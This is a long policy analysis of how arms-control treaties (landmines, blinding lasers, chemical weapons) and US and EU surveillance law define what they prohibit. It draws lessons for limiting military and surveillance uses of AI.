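The Mine Ban Treaty of 1997 forbids anti-personnel mines, which it defines as mines that are "designed to be exploded" by a person's "presence, proximity or contact" and will injure, incapacitate or kill. A guide from the ICRC calls such mines "victim" actuated because the person who steps on the mine or catches the tripwire sets it off. The American Claymore mine is lawful if a soldier fires it by hand through a cable but counts as an anti-personnel mine if it has a tripwire, so an inspector only has to look at what is attached to it.

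A 1996 protocol to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons defined an anti-personnel mine as one "primarily designed" to be exploded by a person, which allowed a state to claim that killing people was a mine's secondary purpose. The Mine Ban Treaty dropped "primarily". Canada's mine statute goes further and covers mines "designed, altered or intended" to be exploded by a person, so it also applies to an anti-vehicle mine that soldiers have altered for that purpose.

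The treaty does not ban mines meant for vehicles, even those with an anti-handling device, which sets off the mine when someone tries to tamper with it or "otherwise intentionally" disturb it. Since the negotiations ended in 1997, the International Campaign to Ban Landmines has argued that the treaty's definitions do ban a vehicle mine if a person can set it off by accident, for example by stumbling over it, according to Landmine and Cluster Munition Monitor's *Antivehicle Mines with Antihandling Devices*. Several governments reply that a mine designed for vehicles falls outside the treaty, whatever is attached to it.

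The campaign's reading gives the word "intentionally" some effect and fits the treaty's purpose better. But the governments can cite the phrase "as opposed to a person", which seems to classify mines by their intended target. The treaty would have avoided the dispute if it had set a minimum force and angle of tilt below which a vehicle mine must not explode, because engineers could then have tested any model on a bench.

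This treaty has stronger procedures than the cluster munitions treaty. A majority of the parties present and voting can send up to nine experts into a country on 72 hours' notice, for up to 14 days. The host may shield sensitive equipment, but must then make every reasonable effort to show in another way that it is complying. A similar provision would suit military software, because governments will always refuse to show some of it.

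### Design purpose: blinding lasers

The *Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons* (1995), part of the CCW, bans the use and transfer of lasers "specifically designed" to cause permanent blindness. The ban applies whether blinding is the laser's only combat function or one of several, so a manufacturer cannot avoid the ban by adding a second function. Senator Slotkin's bill lacks this safeguard in its ban on using AI "solely" to monitor protests. The protocol defines permanent blindness as an uncorrectable loss of sight that leaves vision worse than 20/200 on an eye test using both eyes together.

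The word "designed" made the ban acceptable to armies that already relied on lasers to measure distances and guide bombs. Laser Focus World's *Vienna meeting sets ban on blinding laser weapons* reports that in January 1995 the American delegate Michael Matheson still opposed any such protocol because it would cause difficulties for legitimate lasers. Nine months later the parties adopted wording that did not restrict those lasers. Article 3 also exempts blinding as a side effect of legitimate use, including use against optical equipment. The ban protects only the naked eye or an eye with glasses or contact lenses, so it does not cover a soldier looking through binoculars.

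Dazzlers, which briefly overwhelm a person's sight, therefore remain lawful. But whether a beam dazzles or blinds depends on its power, the distance and the length of exposure, so a device that is harmless at 500 metres might burn a retina at 20. The Federation of American Scientists points out that even a low-power beam can destroy the part of the retina responsible for fine detail. An army could also deliberately aim a laser rangefinder at people's eyes. Article 1 would not ban this, because the rangefinder was not designed to blind, though Article 2 requires feasible precautions against blinding. The CIA inferred from more than 4,000 documented eye injuries among Iranian soldiers in the 1980s that Iraq had deliberately aimed some lasers at their eyes, but under the protocol such injuries alone would not prove a breach.

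The protocol provides for no declarations or inspections, so nobody has the job of checking compliance. The best evidence of a weapon's design purpose is in the manufacturer's files, though manufacturers sometimes publish it. In 1995 the Chinese state company Norinco advertised its ZM-87 laser as able to injure enemy soldiers' eyes. After the ban, a sensible company would describe the same laser as a dazzler. No army is known to have used a purpose-built blinding laser on a large scale since the ban, but it is hard to say how much of this restraint is due to the protocol's wording, because most armies did not yet have such weapons and dazzlers gave them an alternative. The Geneva group faced the same choice and preferred a definition based on capability to one based on design purpose.

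### Purpose of use: chemical weapons

The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 takes the broadest approach, treating every toxic chemical, and every ingredient for making one, as a chemical weapon "except where intended for purposes not prohibited", as long as the types and quantities fit those purposes. Lawyers call this the general purpose criterion. Under it, a waterworks can lawfully use chlorine, but the same chemical counts as a weapon if someone puts it in a bomb. The permitted purposes include industry, farming, medicine, research, protection against chemical weapons and law enforcement.

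Because the definition names no chemicals, it covers even chemicals that nobody has invented yet. In 2018 attackers in Salisbury, England, poisoned a former Russian intelligence officer with a nerve agent from the Novichok group, which was on none of the treaty's lists. It still counted as a chemical weapon under the treaty because murder is not a permitted purpose. The parties added Novichoks to the lists the following year, making them subject to routine declarations.

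Inspectors use the lists, rather than the definition, to decide where to look. Schedule 1 contains nerve agents such as sarin, which have hardly any peaceful use, and no country may have more than one tonne of them in total. Schedule 3 contains chemicals that industry makes in bulk, such as phosgene, and governments must declare any plant that produces more than 30 tonnes of one in a year. Inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) visit declared plants, examine their records and can take samples.

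The phrase about types and quantities lets inspectors partly check purpose, even though they cannot see what a factory owner intends. If they find that the factory bought 100 tonnes of an ingredient but sold products containing only 20, the owner has to account for the other 80.

Inspection is expensive. The OPCW has about 500 staff and spends roughly €80 million a year. It also depends on governments to declare the right plants. A party can demand a "challenge inspection" of any site in another party's territory, but none did so in the treaty's first 25 years. Syria joined in 2013 and declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, which other countries helped to destroy. OPCW investigators later concluded from samples, munition fragments and witness accounts that the Syrian air force had dropped sarin and chlorine after Syria joined. No inspectorate could have tracked every cylinder of chlorine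 in Syria, because the country needs chlorine to treat drinking water.

The law enforcement exception in the Chemical Weapons Convention was another weakness. In 2002 Russian forces pumped an anaesthetic into a Moscow theatre where militants were holding hundreds of hostages, and more than 120 of them died. Russia could call this law enforcement. The parties did not decide until 2021, by 85 votes to 10, that spraying chemicals that act on the central nervous system does not count as permitted law enforcement.

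### Leaving the treaties

Lithuania's parliament voted in July 2024 to leave the cluster munitions treaty, by 103 votes to one with four abstentions, according to Defence Blog's *Lithuania exits cluster munitions convention amid geopolitical tensions*. The defence minister argued that such conventions matter when all countries adhere to them, and Russia does not. The withdrawal took effect in March 2025. According to the ICRC, no state had ever withdrawn from a global humanitarian treaty before.

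Five withdrawals from the Mine Ban Treaty followed. The demining charity MAG recorded that Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania left on 27 December 2025. Finland left on 10 January 2026 and Poland on 20 February. Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026) counts 162 remaining members. Abramson's *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty* (2026) reports that Finland, Lithuania and Poland plan to produce new mines.

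A withdrawal takes effect after six months, but if the country is then at war, it stays bound until the war ends. This rule already bound Ukraine. Delval and Rogers (2026), in *Legality and Reality*, argue that the other five left while they still lawfully could. The rule keeps a country from dropping the ban when it most wants the weapon, but it also gives a country that fears war a reason to leave early. An AI treaty with the same rule would create the same incentive.

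None of the five states that left the Mine Ban Treaty justified leaving by claiming that the mines it wanted fell outside the treaty's definition. That claim would have been absurd for a mine that explodes when a person steps on it. The states had to notify the other parties and the UN Security Council, explain their reasons and wait six months, so their withdrawals were known before they took effect. Under a ban on mines "without appropriate human judgment", they could have stayed in the treaty, laid the same mines and declared their judgment appropriate.

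Ukraine could not leave the Mine Ban Treaty, but in July 2025 it announced that it was suspending it, arguing that nobody could have foreseen the present circumstances when it joined. Delval and Rogers find this argument hard to sustain, since the treaty exists to restrain the use of mines in war. The other parties rejected the suspension in December. Human Rights Watch's *Statement on Compliance to the Mine Ban Treaty Intersessional Meeting* (2026) describes signs that Ukraine makes and uses anti-personnel mines, including posts by its own military units on social media. Ukraine promised in 2023 to investigate earlier allegations but has given no update, and it has not filed its annual report. Thailand accuses Cambodia of laying mines along their border, which Cambodia denies.

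Exact wording therefore makes it hard to pass off a forbidden weapon as a permitted one, but a government can still deny or withhold the facts. The cluster munitions treaty's good compliance record is also partly due to its membership. Russia, China and the United States never joined, so the treaty did not bind the states with the most use for the weapon.

### What carries over to software

Drafters can't limit software by weight, and its size would reveal little about what it does, but they can set numerical limits on its use, such as how many minutes a weapon searches, how large an area it covers, or how many people a system scores. The evidence of compliance would then be a log rather than a physical object. A Skeet submunition's weight stays at 3.4 kilograms, but someone can change a search limit in a settings file and change it back after the attack. Enforcing a numerical limit on software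 therefore depends on how well its logs are protected.

Failure rates are easier to test in software than in submunitions. Three hundred test firings are expensive, while a target-recognition model can process 300,000 images in an afternoon. The main difficulty is finding images that resemble a real battlefield.

The trigger is the part of the earlier definitions that carries over best. For weapons, it is the sensor reading that leads to force without a further human decision. This is a radar signal for W2, the Harpy, and the pilot's click for W3, the self-steering drone. The ICRC's proposed ban on targeting people borrows the mine treaty's wording for this reason. The dispute over vehicle mines would also return in a new form, because a program trained to recognise trucks may also react to a family on a tractor. An inspector could at least test the program on thousands of tractors and count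 its mistakes.

Rules can also limit surveillance by what triggers it. A rule on S2, the face search, could allow a search only when an officer submits a photograph under a case number, and forbid any search that starts because a face appeared in the footage. The same rule would let an agency profile someone from purchased phone locations (S1) only after opening a case on that person. The log would record what started each search or profile.

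A test based on design purpose works poorly for general-purpose AI. A language model can rank intercepted calls (S3) an hour after an agency installs it, even though its developers did not specifically design it to do so. The test is more useful for specialised models. If a company has trained a drone's software on thousands of images labelled "person", those labels are evidence of design purpose, much like Norinco's brochure.

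Limits on general models would therefore have to be defined by the purpose of use, which covers new models as easily as the chemical treaty covers new poisons. They would also need equivalents of that treaty's declarations and its checks of quantities against declared purposes. An agency might declare that it uses a model to translate 500 intercepted calls a week, and an auditor who found five million in the usage records would ask it to explain the difference. A company that runs the model on its own servers could supply those records. If a copy runs on the agency's own closed network, only the agency has the records, and it could delete them without leaving the kind of traces that sarin leaves in soil.

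## Mass surveillance in United States law

American law has no general definition of mass surveillance against which an auditor could check usage records. Agencies instead apply narrower terms, mainly "electronic surveillance", "targeting", "bulk collection" and "collection", and an activity that most people would call mass surveillance can fall outside all of them. Contracts that borrow these terms, such as OpenAI's with the Pentagon, have the same gaps.

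### Surveillance, targeting, bulk and collection

The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) of 1978 set up a secret court, now of eleven federal judges, to approve spying for foreign intelligence. The act's definition of "electronic surveillance" covers four ways of using a surveillance device:

1. obtaining the contents of communications by intentionally targeting a particular, known US person who is in the United States;
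2. obtaining, inside the United States, the contents of a wire communication to or from someone in the country, without the consent of anyone involved;
3. intentionally obtaining the contents of a radio communication when the sender and all recipients are in the country;
4. monitoring in the United States to obtain other information, for example with a hidden microphone.

Except in the second case, the definition also requires a reasonable expectation of privacy and circumstances in which police would need a warrant. It covers the moment a device obtains information. Whether it applies does not depend on how many people are recorded or what an agency later does with the recordings.

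Section 702, which Congress added to FISA in 2008, let agencies obtain foreigners' communications from American companies without a separate court order for each foreigner. Its main term is "targeting". The target had to be abroad and could not be a US person (chiefly a citizen or lawful permanent resident). The *Annual Statistical Transparency Report* (2026), from the office that oversees American intelligence agencies, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, defines a target as the person, group or foreign power that the government wants to collect information about and that uses a "selector", such as a phone number. It estimates that there were 349,823 targets in 2025, up from 291,824 the year before.

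When an American emails one of those targets, the agency receives the email even though the American is not a target. Lawyers call this "incidental" collection because the agency is not aiming at the American, however many such emails it collects. Section 702 also forbade "reverse targeting", naming a foreigner as a target in order to read an American's messages. This rule depends on the agency's purpose, which an auditor would find as hard to verify as the purpose for which a laser was designed.

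Executive Order 14086, which President Biden signed in 2022, defines "bulk collection" as collecting large quantities of signals intelligence "without the use of discriminants", such as specific identifiers or selection terms. Under this definition, an agency that uses a list of phone numbers to collect 100 million calls has not collected in bulk. The order permits bulk collection for six purposes, including countering terrorism, espionage and cyberattacks, if agencies cannot reasonably obtain the information through targeted collection. The order covers only signals intelligence, and a president can revoke it.

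The Defense Department's intelligence manual, DoDM 5240.01, defines "collection" for the military's intelligence agencies, including the National Security Agency (NSA). Under the department's 1982 rules, an agency had "collected" electronic data only after processing it into intelligible form, so it could store millions of recordings and maintain that it had not collected them. Since 2016, information has counted as collected when the agency receives it, whether or not the agency keeps it. Duties such as deciding within a time limit whether to keep data on US persons therefore start earlier. There are exceptions for data that only momentarily passes through a computer system and for web pages that an employee views without copying or using them.

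The new definition is better because two reviewers can check when a file arrived. But the old one had the accidental advantage of giving processing a legal consequence. If a model had transcribed stored recordings, they would have become collected information. Under the 2016 manual, the recordings already count as collected, so transcribing them is not a new collection.

### The specific selection term

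The clearest American success in limiting mass surveillance concerned phone records. Section 215 of the USA Patriot Act let the government demand business records relevant to an investigation. From 2006 the FISA court accepted that this could cover virtually all the call records of certain phone companies. The companies sent them to the NSA daily, under orders that the court renewed about every 90 days, according to the *Report on the Government's Use of the Call Detail Program* (2020) by the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, a federal watchdog. The records showed who called whom, when and for how long, but not what they said.

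Before an analyst could search the records for a number, one of 22 officials had to find a reasonable suspicion that the number was associated with a terrorist group. The analyst could then look up that number's contacts, their contacts, and the contacts of those contacts (three "hops"). This rule restricted only searches, and the NSA already held everybody's records.

Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, exposed the programme in 2013. The board concluded the next year that Section 215 had not authorised it. In the Congressional Record's *USA FREEDOM Act* (2015), Senator Patrick Leahy said his bill would end bulk collection of Americans' phone records and replace it with a more targeted programme. Congress passed the act on 2 June 2015.

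The act prohibited orders for business records without a "specific selection term". For call records, the term had to be one that "specifically identifies an individual, account, or personal device". The definition was somewhat wider for other business records, but a city, a zip code, an area code or the name of a phone company was not enough by itself. A reviewer could therefore tell from the order alone that a request for every customer of one company was prohibited.

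The board describes how the NSA obtained call records under the new law:

1. The government showed the FISA court a reasonable suspicion that a term, in practice a phone or device number, was associated with a foreign power engaged in international terrorism.
2. The NSA looked up the number's contacts in its own databases and sent both the number and the contacts to the phone companies.
3. The companies returned records of calls involving any of these numbers.
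4. The NSA's system sent newly found direct contacts back to the companies, which kept returning records until the order expired.

The agency thus received records up to two hops from the original number, and everyone else's stayed with the phone companies.

The only figure for the old programme is a rough one from 2014, when the board wrote that the NSA was potentially collecting "billions of records per day" (quoted in The Washington Times, 2017). The later figures are official annual totals, though they include duplicates. Just Security provides the numbers of orders and targets for 2016 and 2017, and the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse provides the number of targets for 2018.

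| Period | Court orders | Targets | Call records received |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bulk programme | Renewed about every 90 days | None needed | Potentially billions a day |
| 2016 | 40 | 42 | 151 million |
| 2017 | 40 | 40 | 534 million |
| 2018 | 14 | 11 | 434 million |

Even at one billion records a day, the old programme would have collected the 2017 total in about 13 hours. The reduction was therefore very large, although collecting 434 million records for 11 targets does not seem very targeted.

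The second hop explains most of this. If every phone number has *k* contacts, and none of them overlap, one starting number leads to

*k* + *k*²

others. With 100 contacts each, that is 10,100 numbers per target, or about 111,000 for 11 targets. In fact the 2018 records involved more than 19 million phone numbers, or about 1.7 million per target, which would require every number to have some 1,300 contacts. Few people call that many others. A small number of very busy lines, such as those of companies that phone thousands of customers, probably account for much of the total. ODNI noted that the figures include numbers used for marketing.

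The records also came from several companies for months at a time, so the same phone number could appear repeatedly. According to SC Magazine, ODNI attributed the 2017 jump to changes in the number of approved selection terms and in how much data the companies kept. The number of orders had not changed, so a count of orders alone would not have shown the increase. Outsiders noticed it because the 2015 act also required ODNI to publish statistics on call records.

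A selection term limits where a search starts but not how far it spreads. Congress could have capped the number of records per order, or excluded phone numbers with more than a set number of contacts, such as 500. Limiting searches to one hop would have reduced the number of records far more, but might have missed an accomplice who communicated through an intermediary.

The new programme ended partly because the data was unreliable. One company sent wrong numbers for the people receiving calls, and the NSA's system then requested the contacts of those wrong numbers. The agency could not separate good records from bad, so it deleted its records in 2018 and again in 2019, except those already used in intelligence reports, and stopped collecting more. In four years the programme had contributed to 15 intelligence reports, two of which gave the FBI information it did not already have. The board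 found no deliberate abuse.

The explicit ban on collecting business records in bulk expired in March 2020, when Congress let the relevant provisions lapse. The older law that came back into force is narrower in most respects. It covers only a few types of business, such as phone companies and car rental firms, and requires specific facts suggesting that the person concerned is a foreign power or its agent. The old programme is therefore unlikely to return under this law. Separate bans on bulk collection through other FISA powers and through national security letters, which are demands that the FBI issues without a judge, did not expire.

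### Data that an agency can buy

An agency that can buy records does not need a selection term to get them. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court ruled 5–4 that police generally need a warrant to obtain a week or more of a phone's location history from a phone company. Police had obtained 127 days of Timothy Carpenter's location records without one. Until then, the government had relied on the third-party doctrine, under which people lose constitutional protection for information they voluntarily give to a company. The court refused to apply the doctrine to these records because they reveal so much and people can hardly avoid producing them.

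*Carpenter* concerned records that the government had compelled a company to hand over, and the majority expressly left aside techniques involving national security. In January 2021 the Defense Intelligence Agency told Senator Ron Wyden that it did not read the ruling as requiring a warrant for commercially available data. A 1986 statute restricts what phone and internet companies may give the government, but it does not cover data brokers that got the same kind of information from apps.

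A panel advising the director of national intelligence raised concerns about these purchases in a January 2022 report, which her office declassified in June 2023. The panel found that commercially available information now covers nearly everyone and includes details that agencies could once have obtained only through targeted collection, if at all. It pointed out that no government could have compelled billions of people to carry tracking devices, but that phones had much the same effect. It also recommended that the agencies catalogue what they were buying, which suggests that nobody had a complete list.

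ODNI responded with a policy framework in May 2024. It requires agencies to document their purchases of "sensitive" commercial data, assess the risks and add safeguards such as access controls. Data can qualify as sensitive if it contains a "substantial volume" of personal information about US persons, but the framework does not give a number for "substantial". It also does not require a warrant, and a later director can rewrite it.

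The Defense Department's manual makes purchases even easier, because its definition of "publicly available" information includes anything the public can obtain "by subscription or purchase". This covers the phone locations of a whole city if members of the public could buy them, even though few would. The manual does require officials to consider whether the volume and sensitivity of the data call for stronger safeguards.

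The House of Representatives tried to close the gap in April 2024 by passing the Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act, 219 to 199. The bill would have required a court order for much of the data that police and intelligence agencies now buy, but the Senate did not pass it. Senator Slotkin's 2026 bill would narrow the gap, but only for the Pentagon's use of AI.

The most important recent change came on 29 June 2026, when the Supreme Court decided *Chatrie v. United States*. Police investigating a bank robbery in Virginia had used a "geofence" warrant to obtain data from Google about phones within 150 metres of the scene. Three rounds of narrowing led them to Okello Chatrie. The majority held that obtaining this data was a search under the Fourth Amendment, which protects people against unreasonable searches. The government argued that two hours of movements were too little to count as a search,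 but the court replied that the amendment applies regardless of "the quality or quantity of information" obtained.

*Chatrie* therefore removes one problem with the word "mass", because an agency cannot avoid the Fourth Amendment by taking only a small part of each person's location history. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, welcomed the protection against even short-term tracking (Crocker and Lynch, 2026, *Victory! Supreme Court Says Constitution Protects People's Location Data*). The 6–3 decision did not ban geofence warrants (Macdonald, 2026, *The Supreme Court just limited police access to your phone's location trail*).

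The Supreme Court has not decided whether *Chatrie* also covers data that agencies buy. If people keep a reasonable expectation of privacy in data that Google holds, it seems odd that they should lose it when a broker sells similar data. But a government lawyer can answer that a willing seller is different from a company under a court order. People have little chance to challenge a purchase in court if the agency keeps it secret.

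### Three uses under four definitions

The three surveillance examples show how little the four terms overlap.

| Term | S1: profiles from purchased phone locations | S2: face search over stored video | S3: sorting intercepts that contain citizens' calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electronic surveillance (FISA) | No, because a seller supplies the data | Usually no for cameras in public places | Yes if the agency takes a citizen's call from a cable in the United States; often no if it does so abroad |
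| Targeting (Section 702) | Does not apply | Does not apply | Only the foreigner is a target |
| Bulk collection (Executive Order 14086) | Not signals intelligence, so outside the order | Outside the order | No if the agency started from a phone number; yes if it took everything on a cable |
| Collection (Defense Department manual) | Yes, on receipt | Yes, if a military intelligence agency receives the footage | Yes, on receipt |

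If a military intelligence agency buys the data, S1 counts as collection, but the manual permits it under fairly light conditions. If the FBI buys the data, none of the four terms applies, and the FBI follows its own guidelines and the 2024 framework. Building the profiles is not a separate regulated act under any of the four definitions.

S2 resembles the phone-records programme before 2015 because the agency already holds footage of everybody and searches it with one photograph. The photograph narrows the search, as a selection term would, but did not limit what was recorded. In *Carpenter*, the Supreme Court expressly left conventional tools such as security cameras alone, but it was also concerned about technology that lets police retrace anyone's past movements. That description fits a face search over months of video rather well. In 2021 a federal appeals court relied on *Carpenter*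 to rule against Baltimore's use of aerial cameras to trace people's movements. It is still unclear how far that reasoning applies to ordinary street cameras.

S3 is the best regulated of the three because the FISA court must approve the procedures for collecting and searching the intercepts. But these rules mostly govern who can be targeted and who can search for an American's name. They do much less to regulate software that analyzes all the intercepts.

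### When analysis becomes cheap

For decades, the shortage of analysts limited surveillance more reliably than any statute. Suppose an agency lawfully holds a million hours of recorded calls. An analyst who listens for 2,000 hours a year would need 500 years to hear them all, so most citizens' calls would remain unheard. If a model can transcribe and summarise an hour for ten cents, a modest price assumed here for illustration, processing every recording would cost $100,000. Because the agency would acquire no new data, a law about acquisition would not require it to seek permission.

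The call-records programme already had this weakness. The board found that the programme's court-approved procedures governed how the NSA handled, kept and shared the records but did not regulate searches. Analysts had to justify searches that used Americans' identifiers, but only because their software required this for other data. By the NSA's count, analysts used 164,682 search terms associated with US persons in 2018, up from 22,360 in 2016. Some of the terms, such as email addresses, could not have matched a phone record.

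Section 702 requires FBI staff to write a justification and get approval from a supervisor or lawyer before searching the data collected under it for a US person. But the statute defines a query as using one or more terms to retrieve communications. A model that ranks every intercepted call by how suspicious it sounds may put a citizen at the top of an analyst's list without anyone entering the citizen's name. The government could treat the model's instructions as search terms, but the wording does not clearly require this. So the published number of queries might fall even as software examines more Americans' calls.

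AI can also reveal more about people by combining separate data sources. Once a model has inferred where an unnamed phone's owner sleeps and works, it can match those places with address and employment records to find the owner's name. Even if each data purchase complies with the rules, the combined profile may reveal as much as a wiretap.

Congress can regulate how agencies use data after collection, as it has done for FBI queries. Defenders of the present rules can fairly object that analysis is harder to regulate than acquisition, because a data transfer happens on a specific date, while an agency may run thousands of analyses a day, some only to remove duplicates or translate a text. But computers can easily log these operations.

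### Is the existing oversight enough?

The government's case is stronger than critics sometimes allow. Under Section 702, the FISA court reviews the targeting, search and privacy procedures every year and can order changes. Under the 2024 reforms described in ODNI's report, the Justice Department must audit every FBI search for a US person within 180 days. Deliberate misconduct has mandatory consequences. *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026) reports that FBI searches for US persons fell from 119,383 in 2022 to 7,413 in 2025. The NSA reported its own errors in the call-records programme, and the board found that the agency usually chose the narrower reading of its powers when in doubt.

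Supporters also stress the value of the intelligence. The government says that more than 60% of the items in the president's daily briefing draw to some degree on Section 702, as McDaniel (2026) reports in *A key U.S. spy tool is set to lapse on Friday*. The Senate Republican Leader's *Senate Democrats Must Not Let FISA Section 702 Lapse* (2026) quotes the Joint Chiefs of Staff warning that losing the programme would increase the risk to American forces.

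Civil-liberties groups answer that the officials who approve and audit the FBI's searches all work for the executive branch. In a letter of 12 November, EFF and more than 25 other groups asked Congress to require a warrant or other court order before agencies search for Americans' private communications, and to close the gap for purchased data. *Victory! 702 has Expired!* (McKinney, 2026) stresses that the Section 702 programme routinely collects Americans' emails, messages and calls.

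The value of the intelligence is a good argument for collecting foreigners' communications but a weak one against the warrant, because the warrant would apply only when an agency searches for an American. Delay is a stronger objection, since an analyst following a plot may have only hours. An emergency exception with court review afterwards would mostly answer this objection. The call-records programme had such an exception, which gave the government seven days to seek approval.

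The drop in searches shows that internal controls can work, but also how much depended on them, since much the same statute had allowed sixteen times as many searches three years earlier. Outside checks have meanwhile weakened. In January 2025 President Trump removed the oversight board's three Democratic members, leaving it without a quorum. The law gives the government 180 days to complete a declassification review of important FISA court opinions. *Trump Administration Ignores Statutory Deadline to Declassify FISA Court Opinion* (Baratta, 2026) reported in September that the deadline had passed almost two weeks earlier. The court's March order on Section 702 was still unpublished on 4 December, so outsiders could not see how the judges were interpreting the terms.

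### An expired law that still operates

Congress could not agree on these questions, and Section 702 expired on 12 June 2026. Collection continues because the FISA court approved another year of it in March, and the transition rules keep existing orders in force until they run out (Congressional Research Service, *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal*, 2026). The approval lasts until 17 March 2027, according to Sledge's *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (2026). Companies must still comply, though in June it was unclear whether agencies could add new foreign targets under the old approval, Defense One (2026) reported.

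If Congress does nothing by then, the government will generally need an order for each target it wants to monitor inside the United States, with probable cause to believe the target is a foreign power or its agent. Obtaining 350,000 such orders a year would be impossible in practice. One pending bill, H.R. 8035, would only extend Section 702, while S. 3893 would require a warrant for searches using Americans' identifiers.

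Supporters hope to attach a renewal to the annual defence bill before a new Congress with Democratic majorities meets in January. Representative Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, warned that a later renewal would produce "a very different 702" (Baratta, 2026, *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying*). Wyden opposes a renewal without major reforms and told Sledge that he had never felt so close to achieving them. As of early December, Congress had not settled the matter.

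### The European court's list

The European Court of Human Rights took a different approach in *Big Brother Watch and Others v. the United Kingdom* (2021). It did not forbid bulk interception. It treated interception as a process whose intrusion on privacy grows as an agency gathers communications, applies selectors, examines the results and then keeps or shares them. National law must therefore contain safeguards from beginning to end and define:

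1. the grounds on which authorities may approve bulk interception;
2. the circumstances in which they may intercept a person's communications;
3. the procedure for authorisation;
4. the procedures for selecting, examining and using the material;
5. the precautions for sharing it;
6. the limits on how long interception and storage last, and when the agency must destroy the material;
7. supervision by an independent authority with power to deal with breaches;
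8. independent review afterwards, with similar powers.

Britain's former system failed because a minister rather than an independent body approved the warrants, the warrant applications did not specify the categories of selectors, and analysts could use selectors linked to a particular person without first getting internal authorisation. A reviewer could check these findings against documents.

The court has no authority over the United States, and its list contains standards as well as rules. For example, the list does not specify how many days are too long. But the fourth item covers the examination and use of intercepted material, so a government that let a model rank citizens' calls (S3) would need legal procedures for the ranking itself. Because the list was written for interception, an agency that bought phone locations from a broker (S1) could argue that it did not apply.

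## The European Union's ban on live face recognition by police

American law mostly regulates how agencies acquire data, but the European Union's 2024 AI Act also forbids certain uses of AI. Article 5(1)(h) bars police from using live face recognition or similar technology to identify people in public places, except for three purposes. This provision is the most detailed attempt yet to ban one kind of AI surveillance by statute.

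The ban took effect on 2 February 2025. Two days later the European Commission, the EU's executive, published its interpretation in *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025), which includes dozens of worked examples. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the AI Act means.

### The words of the ban

The ban in Article 5 covers a system only if it meets all of several conditions. These conditions are narrower than "mass surveillance", a phrase the article does not contain.

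The ban covers only the use of live face recognition, so companies may sell it and police may install it. In one of the Commission's examples, police put cameras capable of live face recognition at places of worship, doctors' offices and venues popular with LGBT+ people. The ban allows police to install these cameras but not to identify everyone who walks past. An inspector therefore needs the software's logs, because they would learn little from the cameras alone.

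Article 3(41) defines *remote biometric identification* as identifying people "without their active involvement", typically at a distance, by comparing their biometric data with a reference database. Biometric data includes faces, voices and ways of walking. A passport gate that compares a traveller with the photograph in their own passport only verifies an identity, so it is outside the ban. The Commission also excludes an entrance camera at a nuclear plant that checks a visitor's face against a terrorist watchlist after refusing them entry, because the visitor stepped up to the camera. This second exclusion is less convincing, since the visitor took part in an entry check, not a watchlist search. If the same reasoning applied to stadium turnstiles, police could avoid the ban by running watchlist searches with cameras at the turnstiles instead of on the ceiling.

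Article 3(44) defines a *publicly accessible space* as any physical place that an undetermined number of people can enter, whoever owns it and even if entry requires a ticket. This includes shops, trains and concert halls, but not prisons, border control areas, offices with badge entry or the internet. Two reviewers with a floor plan would usually agree on whether a place qualifies.

*For the purposes of law enforcement* means for preventing, investigating or prosecuting crimes, carrying out sentences or guarding against threats to public security, whether the police do this themselves or somebody else does it on their behalf. The ban doesn't cover a shopping mall that looks for shoplifters on its own account, but it does apply if the police entrust the mall with the search. Acting "on behalf" of the police requires their instructions and supervision, so a mall that searched on its own initiative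 and phoned the police after every match would probably fall outside the ban. It would still have to comply with data protection law, under which the Dutch regulator warned a supermarket against using face recognition on shoplifters.

### When "real-time" ends

The last element, "real-time", is the hardest to apply. Under Article 3(42), a system works in real time if it captures, compares and identifies "without a significant delay". A system with a short delay also counts, so that police cannot avoid the ban by waiting a moment. The Act sets no limit in seconds or minutes.

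According to the Commission, a delay is significant at least when the person has probably left the place where the camera recorded them. By that test, a search ten minutes after recording is live at a football match, where the spectators are still in their seats. In a metro station, most passengers have gone by then, so a system that searched every recording ten minutes later could arguably run all day without being "real-time", and still show police where people had been ten minutes earlier. A court might call this circumvention, but a fixed limit would be easier to enforce. If every search within, say, 24 hours of the recording counted as live, an auditor would only have to compare two timestamps.

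The classification matters because the Act does not ban searches of stored video (S2). Article 26(10) sets lighter rules for them. Police looking for a suspect need approval from a court or a binding administrative authority, but can request it up to 48 hours late. They need no approval to make an initial identification of a potential suspect from objective facts linked to the crime. The search must have some connection to an offence, a criminal proceeding, a threat of crime or a missing person, but it is not limited to a list of serious crimes.

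In the Commission's example, a protest organiser fails to notify the authorities, an offence punishable by up to six months in prison, and police compare street camera footage with photographs from social media. Article 5 permits this, but it may breach human rights law. In *Glukhin v. Russia* (2023), the European Court of Human Rights found the use of face recognition against a peaceful protester disproportionate.

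The other two surveillance examples are further from what the ban covers. Profiles built from phone locations (S1) use no biometric data. Software that sorts intercepted calls (S3) might recognise voices, but a phone call does not take place in a publicly accessible physical space.

### Three exceptions

Police may use live identification if it is "strictly necessary" for one of three purposes:

1. searching for specific victims of abduction, human trafficking or sexual exploitation, or for missing persons;
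2. preventing a "specific, substantial and imminent" threat to life or physical safety, or a genuine threat of a terrorist attack that is present or foreseeable;
3. locating or identifying someone suspected of a crime listed in Annex II, provided that the maximum sentence in that country is at least four years.

Annex II has 16 entries, including terrorism, murder, rape, drug trafficking, environmental crime and sabotage. Reviewers can look up both the list and the maximum sentence for an offence. Burglary isn't listed, so police may not use live face recognition to find a burglar, even if they have a description and would limit the search to one neighbourhood and one weekend.

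Article 5(2) adds that police may use the system only to confirm the identity of "the specifically targeted individual". In the Commission's example, police at a festival may not scan the crowd against a general watchlist in the hope of catching wanted criminals. They may look for one man wanted for drug trafficking if they have his photograph and reason to believe he will be there. An auditor could check whether the photograph and the reason were on file before the search began.

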